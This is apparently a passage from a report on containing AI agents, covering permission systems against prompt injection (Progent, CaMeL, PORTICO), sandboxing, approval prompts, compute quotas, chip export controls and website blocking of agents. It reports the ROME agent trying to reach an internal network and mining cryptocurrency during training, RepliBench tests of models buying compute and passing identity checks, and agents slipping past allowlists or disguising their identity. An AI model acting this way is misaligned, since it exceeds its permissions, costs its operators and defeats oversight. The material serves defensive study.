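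The agent also discovers what it needs along the way, from text that an attacker may have written. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine an agent summarising a bug report that turns out to depend on another report. A good summary covers both, so the agent should change its plan because of something it read. A planted instruction changes the plan in the same way. The two differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it moves the agent from the original task, and current systems are poor at tracking either. The operator could clear the agent's context and work out a new policy whenever the task changes, which is secure, but the agent then loses everything it has learned.

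Progent offers the best available answer to the problem of setting permissions, which is to draft a set for each task and control how it grows instead of looking for one correct set. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. A language model reads the request and the list of tools, but no outside text, and writes an initial policy that allows only a search for that email. The to-do list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes adding tools for reading mail, looking up the account name and posting. Once the agent has found the account name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name.

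Progent handles these changes differently. If *A(P)* is the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*,

that is, when every call the new policy allows was already allowed. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind mechanically, does the comparison. Restricting the Slack posts passes. Adding tools doesn't, so it needs approval. Now suppose one of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model that drafts the policy, adding an email-sending tool is an expansion, and an approver can refuse it. Between approvals the set of allowed calls can only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

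On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 percent to 3.9 percent. In these runs the approver automatically accepted every expansion, so the results measure the quality of the drafted rules, not the protection the approval step provides. On AgentDojo, the initial policy without updates reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded, and only 6 percent of updates were expansions.

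Most of the protection thus came from the first draft, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the clearly stated goals in many of the tasks. A request such as "deal with my inbox" would give the model much less information. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that planted text in a tool's result could loosen the rules during an update. The solver detects the loosening, but someone still has to reject it. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to favour one product. The difficulty that Christodorescu and colleagues describe therefore remains, but it is smaller, because someone has to judge a few requests for more permissions instead of defining least privilege for everything the agent might do.

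### Tracking where data came from

A rule that restricts recipients depends on knowing the address in advance. If the user asks the agent to write to "the address Bob gives in his last message", an attacker can plant a message with a false address, and the resulting call looks normal. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by recording where every piece of data came from.

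*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. A *privileged* model sees the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate *quarantined* model reads untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return values, such as an address it found in a message. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. Planted text can therefore corrupt a value, but it can't add a step to the plan, and the policy can block mail to an address that came from an untrusted source. The labels are called capabilities, although they are records attached to data, not tokens that an agent presents.

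CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in force, against 84 percent for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also describes task performance as comparable. In an independent rerun reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack when its policy checks were on, but its usefulness collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. Separating the system into two models therefore doesn't protect much by itself, and the policies that do protect can make it much less useful. The size of the loss probably depends a lot on the model, which has to write a complete plan before it has seen any of the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models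 get better at planning and writing code.

A few attacks may be impossible for any design of this type to stop. If a user tells an agent to read a document and make whatever payment it specifies, she has given the document's author control of the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independently built systems struggled with the same small group of cases, and treats this as a general limit of data tracking. The system can label an instruction as coming from the document, but only the user knows whether she meant to trust it.

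CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the plan contains no approval step, CaMeL may stop the agent only after it has done a long analysis. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a simplified model of every path it could take and checks rules about order, such as "no disconnection before approval", before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan because the simplified model can include paths that could never occur.

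### Permissions that outlast their task

An operator may need to revoke a permission that was reasonable to grant once the agent no longer needs it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents. In its main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one source file and has to carry it through to a second, which it needs for only part of the job. If the agent keeps access to the second file afterwards, an attacker can exploit that access through any planted instruction the agent later reads.

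Santos-Grueiro's monitor, PORTICO, works from a written contract for each task. The contract lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request, what ends each temporary permission, and what it may never do. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO issues a capability that covers that file, that kind of action and that stretch of work. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the capability from the agent's options and rejects any attempt to reuse it. PORTICO runs the tests itself, so ending the permission doesn't depend on the model reporting that it has finished. The file's name stays in the conversation, but the agent can't open the file again without a new grant.

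Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical monitor that never revoked permissions. Over ten runs, both completed the task and made the same decisions up to the point where the permission should have ended. When the agent then tried to read the file again, PORTICO blocked it every time, while the other monitor always allowed it. The result was the same in six further cases where the agent tried to write to a file through an expired permission. A monitor without revocation could hardly have blocked these attempts, so the results confirm that the mechanism works as designed but are little evidence of how often lingering permissions cause harm.

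The broader tests, which used the 30-billion-parameter coding model Qwen3-Coder, give a better idea of the drawbacks. One set had 17 scenarios with tempting resources outside the task, and another had 37 coding tasks, many of which needed extra files partway through.

| What the agent could use | Rate of forbidden actions (17 scenarios) | Tasks completed (37 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 97% |
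| A fixed allowlist | 82% | 97% |
| A coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO, starting permissions only | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with temporary permissions | 0% | 87% |

The fixed allowlist did badly because it couldn't distinguish reading a file the task needed from reading one it didn't. Starting permissions alone were safe but left most jobs unfinished, and adding temporary grants recovered most of the lost completions. The zeros show that PORTICO follows its contract, not that people can write good contracts, because the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as forbidden. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long a contract takes to write. In another group of runs, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 jobs, while a version without revocation completed all 42. The difference arose because some permissions ended too early and the agent sometimes didn't ask for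 new ones.

Ordinary credentials usually expire after a set time, which only roughly matches how long the agent needs them. A token that lasts an hour may expire in the middle of a long job or stay valid for fifty minutes after a short one ends. Ending a permission when a particular event occurs, as PORTICO does, is more exact, but it requires a trustworthy source to report the event.

### One tool that does the work of many

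Restricting named tools does little if the agent also has a shell. An operator can remove the mail tool, but an agent with a shell and a network connection can still send mail by running an existing program or writing one. It can delete files, change settings or call another company's service in the same way. A browser is just as general, particularly one logged in to the user's accounts, because people do most things online by clicking and typing. Progent's rules depend on named tools with structured arguments, and Shi and colleagues say it can't yet handle agents that work by clicking on a screen.

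Developers can list the shell commands an agent is permitted to run, but such a list can fail to restrict it. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues tested a product that used one, an assistant that diagnoses and fixes bugs in GitHub projects. Its developers took the list from commands that the agent had often used in benchmarks, left out those they considered dangerous, and banned certain options for the rest. The list failed because some ordinary commands are general-purpose tools, and because the filter matched patterns of text and did not analyze what a command would do.

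PORTICO tries to identify the files, hosts and changes each command involves, then checks them against the contract. It blocks any command it can't classify unless someone explicitly approves it. Santos-Grueiro claims success only for the commands seen in the experiments, not for every possible shell command. A sturdier approach is to let the agent run any command inside a sandbox that limits file and network access for every program. An operator who gives an agent a shell should therefore treat the tool list mainly as a convenience and rely on the sandbox and limited credentials for protection.

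Eykholt and colleagues at IBM found that both products they tested could run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted access to files and open outbound connections. One, a GitHub assistant, ran in a container that could reach cloud storage holding copies of other projects. The other, a platform for building chatbots, ran users' code in a container that held security certificates and details of internal services, and data from one session could remain in another. The GitHub assistant's developers had assumed infrastructure that had safely hosted ordinary applications would be good enough for an agent. Their monitoring didn't flag the malicious activity because the traffic came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses.

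Two products are too few to estimate how common these faults are, and both tests date from 2025. But the team found similar problems when it examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, in February 2026. OpenClaw typically ran with all the privileges of the person who installed it, and its main session ran outside a sandbox by default. An agent running this way can change its own settings, including those meant to restrict it. OpenClaw had allowlists, but they applied at several levels with complicated rules about which took priority, and Eykholt and colleagues expected users to misconfigure or loosen them.

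### Who supplies the sandbox

A large company's agent platform may not include a sandbox. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared May 2026 documentation for platforms from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (Vertex AI) and Amazon (Bedrock). All four let developers define tools with structured arguments, but Ansari credits only OpenAI with its own sandbox, which had a file system, a shell and installed packages. Anthropic supplied definitions of shell and file-editing tools and left customers to run them in isolation. It also provided a sample container for its tool that operates a computer screen. Amazon offered account permissions to limit what tools could do, and customers supplied the sandbox.

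The count of one is debatable. Ansari puts Google among the suppliers that leave sandboxing to the customer, but also lists Google's usage limits for sandboxes that execute generated code, which suggests that Google was running some. The comparison also covers only developer platforms, so it leaves out finished products such as Claude Code, which has its own sandbox.

If a supplier leaves customers to restrict an agent's access themselves, they can do it badly or skip it. Eykholt and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect every developer to become an expert in securing agents. They want researchers to provide hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call.

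### Asking a person

When no rule settles whether a tool call is safe, the system usually asks the user. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But people who approve nearly every request get into the habit of approving, and this *approval fatigue* makes it easier to miss a harmful one.

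Users also turn off approval prompts. In a February 2026 study of how people use its agents, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That can work for a mistake that develops slowly in a code file, but an email will already have been sent by the time anyone interrupts.

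An approval prompt also protects users only if they can see what they are approving. The team behind the GitHub assistant told Eykholt and colleagues that a user who tagged a bug report for the agent had consented to everything the agent then did. But the report on screen could omit text that the model received, so a careful user could approve it without seeing the instruction the agent would act on.

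Sandboxing helps by reducing how often an AI system has to ask for permission. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it reported that the sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. This was Anthropic's own measurement of its own product, and it didn't report whether people judged the remaining prompts any better. Fewer prompts help most if the remaining ones need judgement, such as a request to send data to a new recipient or to use a credential for the first time.

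## Limiting computing power

An agent that can call only a few tools can still call them thousands of times, and each turn of its loop uses processor time that somebody pays for. The agent's operator can cap how much computing it uses. Cloud providers, chip makers and governments can restrict who rents or buys processors, which affects people and companies as well as agents. Memory also sets a physical limit, because a model runs badly or not at all on a machine without enough memory to hold it.

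### Quotas on a running agent

A *quota* is a fixed limit on how much of a resource an agent may use. Software that the agent cannot access tracks its use. The resources include *accelerators*, processors built for the arithmetic inside AI models (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs), and *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Resource | What the quota counts | What usually happens at the limit |
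|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Share of a processor, or total seconds | The program has to wait, or the system ends it |
| Memory | Bytes in use at one time | Requests for more fail, or the system ends the program |
| Accelerators | Number of chips, or hours on them | The job waits in a queue or stops |
| Tokens | Tokens per minute, per reply or per job | The model service refuses requests or cuts the reply short |
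| Money | Total charges in a period | The provider refuses further use, or only sends a warning |

Slowing a program down does little harm because the job just finishes later. Stopping it can leave a file half written or a database half changed, so a harness should save the program's progress before the quota runs out. Spending is the hardest limit to enforce exactly, because providers often calculate charges some time after the use, and an agent can exceed its budget before the charges are recorded.

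Long jobs use up token quotas quickly because the harness resends the whole growing text to the model on every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, then after *n* turns the model has read 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 tokens. That is about 2.6 million after 50 turns and 10.1 million after 100, so doubling the length of a job roughly quadruples its use. Harnesses can reduce this by shortening old text. A token quota is still a simple way to stop an agent stuck in a loop. If the agent can start helper agents, the quota has to cover all of them together.

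A quota limits how much computing power an agent uses, but not what the agent uses it for. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case involving ROME, a model for coding agents. Its developers were training it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses processors to earn digital money.

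The developers first suspected a faulty traffic setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic occurred while the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent's logs showed that it had started the actions that caused the traffic. None of its tasks included cryptocurrency mining, which took GPU capacity away from training and raised the project's costs.

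Network monitoring raised the alarm, not a count of GPU use. Heavy GPU use would probably have looked normal, because the chips had been set aside for training. The developers' own report of the incident gives no figure for the lost capacity. They describe the mining as a side effect of training the agent to succeed at tasks, but this is an interpretation, since the logs show what the agent did and not why. Two ordinary precautions would have helped. A sandbox for tasks that don't need an accelerator can have an accelerator quota of zero, and blocking outbound network traffic by default stops a miner from sending out the results that earn it money.

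### Accounts, payments and identity checks

To get more computing power than its operator provides, an agent would have to rent it from a cloud provider. A new customer usually signs up with an email address, a phone number and a payment card. The bank that issued the card has already checked the holder's identity. Providers commonly give new accounts a small quota, with few or no advanced accelerators, and consider requests for more case by case. Anyone who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate a contract with the provider's staff.

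These checks exist mainly to prevent fraud and unpaid bills, and they don't establish whether a person or a program is using the account. An agent that holds its user's cloud credential doesn't face them, because the user has already passed them. The credential's permissions and the account's quota limit that agent instead.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied whether models could obtain computing power for themselves. It uses RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the *know your customer* (KYC) identity checks that financial services require. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent on 11 of these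 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60 percent.

Those rates combine all 11 evaluations, so they don't show how often a model passed an identity check. The models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the rented machines and keep access to those machines. The tasks were also simplified, and the Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. Even at 60 percent a step, a chain of four independent steps would succeed only about 13 percent of the time. But these results are more than a year old and the rise was steep, so it would be unwise to rely on an identity check to keep agents out if it was designed for people.

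The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who opens or holds an account. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, explained that the requirement would extend to the providers' foreign resellers. The rule would also let the department restrict cloud access for people engaged in malicious cyber activity. It was still a proposal in March 2025, the date of the copy summarised in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. No final version appears to have followed.

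Customer checks are better suited to training models than to running them. Ansari points out that a company training a large model is usually an identifiable customer committing to a long job. A service that runs finished models receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from programs, and monitoring each request would intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring each training run.

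### Renting chips across borders

US policy on renting chips has moved further, mostly because of China. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but for years it didn't clearly restrict rentals. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of such chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule did not expressly cover a data centre in a country such as Malaysia that kept the chips and sold their computing power to a Chinese company.

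On 12 January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), the bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and penalise violations. The Senate has its own text. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

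BIS then issued an interim rule without waiting for the statute. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". These companies have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips involved. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 units per chip.

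The rule makes exporters responsible for knowing their customers' customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its users, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS also expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's own identity checks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how the control can apply to chips already installed abroad if the operator starts renting them to a covered company. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule makes an exception for computing power used only to recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement.

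It isn't clear that BIS has the authority to do all this. WilmerHale's lawyers note that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, and that it asked Congress for the new statute. BIS now says its 2023 rule covered renting all along. It is accepting comments on the interim rule until 19 January 2027.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act would block sales of newer chips to China for at least 18 months, and it includes provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The defence bill had not yet passed.

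BIS also sets conditions on remote access when it licenses chip sales to China itself. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Enforcement inside China therefore depends on the recipient, and US officials have little means of checking its work.

### How much memory a model needs

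Someone who already owns a computer doesn't need a cloud account, and the remaining question is whether the model fits. A model's weights consist of numbers called *parameters*. A computer stores each one in a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so the memory in bytes is

*memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*.

Developers often store parameters at 16 bits each. *Quantisation* rounds them to fewer bits, which saves memory but reduces accuracy somewhat. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes, or 35 gigabytes.

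| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

These figures leave out working memory. While a model runs, it keeps intermediate results for every token in the text so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, each storing 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, needs about 330 kilobytes per token. A text of 100,000 tokens, which is not unusual for an agent with a long history, then needs about 33 gigabytes, nearly as much as the compressed weights.

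At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters fits on an ordinary laptop. At the same precision, the weights alone of a 70-billion-parameter model slightly exceed the 32 gigabytes on a top gaming graphics card. They fit across two such cards, or in the main memory of a well-equipped desktop computer, where the model runs more slowly. A trillion-parameter model needs at least seven H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and realistically eight or more once working memory is included. Many very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need a different fraction.

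If each copy of the trillion-parameter model needs eight chips, the 750 chips in the BIS threshold could run more than ninety copies. The rule therefore restricts training and large-scale deployment, but it wasn't designed to stop a company, or an agent using a company's account, from running a single copy.

### Open weights and cheaper hardware

A company that serves a model only from its own data centre can cut off a user who breaks the rules, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The AI Security Institute found that people can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals once they have its weights. They can also switch off any separate monitoring software, and the developer can't repair weaknesses discovered later in those copies.

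Hardware is the main remaining limit for an open-weight model, and it weakens first for small models. At 4 bits, the trillion-parameter model needs about 14 times as much memory as the 70-billion-parameter one, or 3.8 doublings. If the memory in an affordable computer doubled every two years, it could hold the larger model nearly eight years after the smaller one. The two-year figure is illustrative, and memory prices can stall or rise. But there will be a gap at any rate of growth, and until it closes, the largest models will need equipment that few people own and that suppliers can track more easily.

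The gap in memory overstates the gap in what people can do, because small models keep improving. The AI Security Institute says the cost of developing a system with a given level of skill has historically fallen quickly. A task that needs a trillion-parameter model today may need a much smaller one in a few years. Defenders can use the time before a dangerous skill becomes cheap and widely available to prepare, a period the Institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

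A small model can also make up for its size by working longer, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best. Ansari gives the example of a skill that would take 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses enough extra computation when it runs. This matters because the legal thresholds count only training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but sets no threshold for the computation used to run it.

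Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, such as monitoring requests and restricting tools, and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial production. They work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skills and resources. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings cover commercial providers, so Ansari treats models run on home computers as a gap in coverage.

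### Where the chips are

The largest models need chips that few factories make, so governments try to control where those chips go. The Chip Security Act, another bill attached to the defence package, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several options. Inspectors could visit the buyer's site, an American company in control of the chips could certify that they were all accounted for, or a trusted server could measure how long a chip takes to answer a message.

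The last option relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives *t* milliseconds after the request came from at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delay. The chip has to sign its reply with its own secret key so that the server can verify which chip replied.

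In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, an opinion piece from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated this method on H100 chips. The demonstration falls short of a system that covers every exported chip. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. But Eastland reports that Nvidia has since announced that it will require *neoclouds* (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt software that can locate processors for US government audits.

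A location check detects a missing chip but doesn't recover it. It also doesn't reveal who is using a chip that stays where it should. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass every location check, so separate rules have to cover remote access.

Smuggling tests how well hardware controls hold, but successful smugglers leave few public records. Some diversions of advanced chips do come to light, so Dorsey, who is arguing for the Chip Security Act, exaggerates in writing that "we have no idea where they go". In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer,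 has also been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). These are accusations, and even convictions would show only that some smuggling occurs, not what share of chips is smuggled.

Trade figures suggest that demand for advanced AI chips moved to wherever the controls were weaker. As the United States tightened its controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of these chips. The National Law Review article attributes much of this to data centres built to rent computing power to Chinese companies, and suggests that some of the chips also went on to China. Import totals can't distinguish the chips used in those data centres from the chips sent on. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to those four countries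 and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients.

All this evidence concerns companies and states that have money, shipping agents and lawyers. Export controls bind exporters, data-centre operators and buyers, not AI agents. An AI agent trying to get more computing power would probably look for an account with unused quota before trying to acquire a chip.

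## Refusal of access by websites, service providers and courts

A website owner can't sandbox somebody else's agent, but can refuse it access to the site or ask a court to stop whoever is responsible for it. Either way, the owner first has to notice that the visitor is an agent. This is difficult because a web server receives only requests, and software can send the same requests that a person's browser sends.

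Many website owners have a commercial reason to try to block AI services, which answer questions using pages that the person asking may never visit. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for letting websites charge agents, cites a study in which people clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 percent when none did. These figures are approximate because they rely on rerunning the searches to work out who had seen a summary.

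### Requests in robots.txt

Websites usually turn automated visitors away with robots.txt, a text file published at a fixed address. Each rule in the file names a *crawler* (a program that fetches web pages in bulk), or uses an asterisk to mean all crawlers, and lists the parts of the site that are off limits. The names match the *user-agent string*, a line of text that a program sends with each request to identify itself. For example, OpenAI's crawler for training data uses the name GPTBot.

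A robots.txt file does not itself block crawlers. A cooperative crawler reads it and stays away from the forbidden pages, but if another crawler requests one of those pages, the server sends it as usual. *terms.txt* calls robots.txt a preference signal that people are using as a licensing system, and adds that newer files such as llms.txt and ai.txt are also declarations with nothing to enforce them.

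Websites use robots.txt to restrict AI companies' crawlers. According to *terms.txt*, between April 2023 and April 2024 these restrictions grew from covering almost none of the text in several large training collections to covering more than 5 percent of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) found that 71 of the 200 domains it examined had barred all robots.

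A website owner who wants to bar some crawlers and admit others has to know their names and purposes. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) distinguishes crawlers that collect training data from those that supply AI search engines and those that fetch a page because a user has just asked about it. However, 64.1 percent of the robots.txt files in its sample contained only rules that applied to all crawlers.

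### How often crawlers obey

The most useful test is in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), which measured how crawlers responded to three versions of robots.txt. The first version told all crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages. The second allowed access to only a small part of the site, and the third barred most crawlers from everything except robots.txt. A crawler that visits rarely will obey the 30-second rule by accident, so the study also measured how often each crawler happened to comply under the site's ordinary file.

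AI search crawlers complied least with the strictest request. They scored 0.895 for the delay, 0.673 for the partial ban and 0.348 for the near-total ban, where 1 means full compliance. Some violations may have come from crawlers using an old copy of the file, but that is unlikely to explain a score as low as 0.348.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, by contrast, cites an earlier finding that crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the non-profit web archive Common Crawl followed robots.txt. Both results could be right. A company's named training crawler is easy to recognise, and breaking the rules would embarrass the company. But when a program fetches one page for one user, its maker can argue that the program is more like a browser than a crawler.

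It is also hard to know whose behaviour these studies measure. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing moderate compliance by AI bots, with some violations caused by *spoofing*, in which one program uses another's name. Spoofing makes the crawler whose name is used look less compliant than it is. A crawler that doesn't identify itself may not be counted as an AI crawler, which makes AI crawlers as a group look more compliant.

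According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for many websites, reported in August 2025 that the AI search company Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler. It did so through programs that didn't identify themselves and from changing networks. Perplexity disputed this. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it had an interest in the finding, but it can also see traffic to far more sites than any single site owner can. None of these measurements covers the shopping and browsing agents of 2026.

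### Checks that a server can enforce

A website that wants to do more than ask has to check something before it sends the page.

| Barrier | What the website checks | What happens if the agent doesn't identify itself |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Nothing | The server sends the page |
| Address blocking | The numeric address the request comes from | The site refuses it only if the address is on a blocklist |
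| Behaviour blocking | The speed, order and manner of requests | The site may slow, test or refuse it, along with some people |
| Login | An account's credential | It gets in if it has a user's credential |
| Payment | Whether somebody has paid | It gets in if it pays |
| Web Bot Auth | A signature made with the operator's secret key | It counts as unsigned traffic, and the site decides what to do |

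Address blocking works best against agents that run in data centres, whose addresses are easy to list. It works badly against an agent on a home connection, because blocking that address also blocks the people who live there. Behaviour blocking relies on signs of automation, such as pages requested faster than anyone could read them, and the site often gives the visitor a puzzle to solve. Stricter settings catch more agents but also turn away more people.

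Websites can require a login or payment without having to tell software from people. A login ties each visit to an account that the owner can close, and a payment compensates the owner whether or not the visitor is human. But both keep out casual readers and search engines, which many small sites depend on for traffic.

*Web Bot Auth* gives an honest agent a way to prove who runs it. Engineers have been developing it through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. Anyone can copy a user-agent string, but producing a valid signature requires the secret key. The signature also covers the website's name and an expiry time, so nobody can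 reuse it on another site or after it expires.

A valid signature lets the website decide whom to admit, block or bill, though it doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well. The bigger limitation is that signing is voluntary. An unsigned agent is in the same group as nearly every human visitor, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. A shop that denied unsigned traffic by default would lose its customers, so it has to keep some kind of blocklist for unsigned visitors. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that this kind of list fails without anyone noticing.

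### An agent in the user's own browser

An agent that works inside its user's browser is especially hard to detect. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, described how the Assistant finds a product on Amazon at a user's request. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon, as it would if the user had clicked.

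Amazon's server therefore receives a request from the customer's usual address and browser, with the customer's login. The user-agent string could identify the Assistant, but Perplexity chose not to use one that did. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon alleged that Comet violated both requirements and that Amazon couldn't distinguish its activity from a person's.

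However, Amazon did at first identify and block the Assistant. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string. Amazon also said its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. So a large retailer can recognise some agents that don't identify themselves if it keeps paying for the work, but a small website probably can't.

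### Amazon against Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it wouldn't allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and it repeated this after the release. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to protect Amazon's advertising. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, it said its agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on the site.

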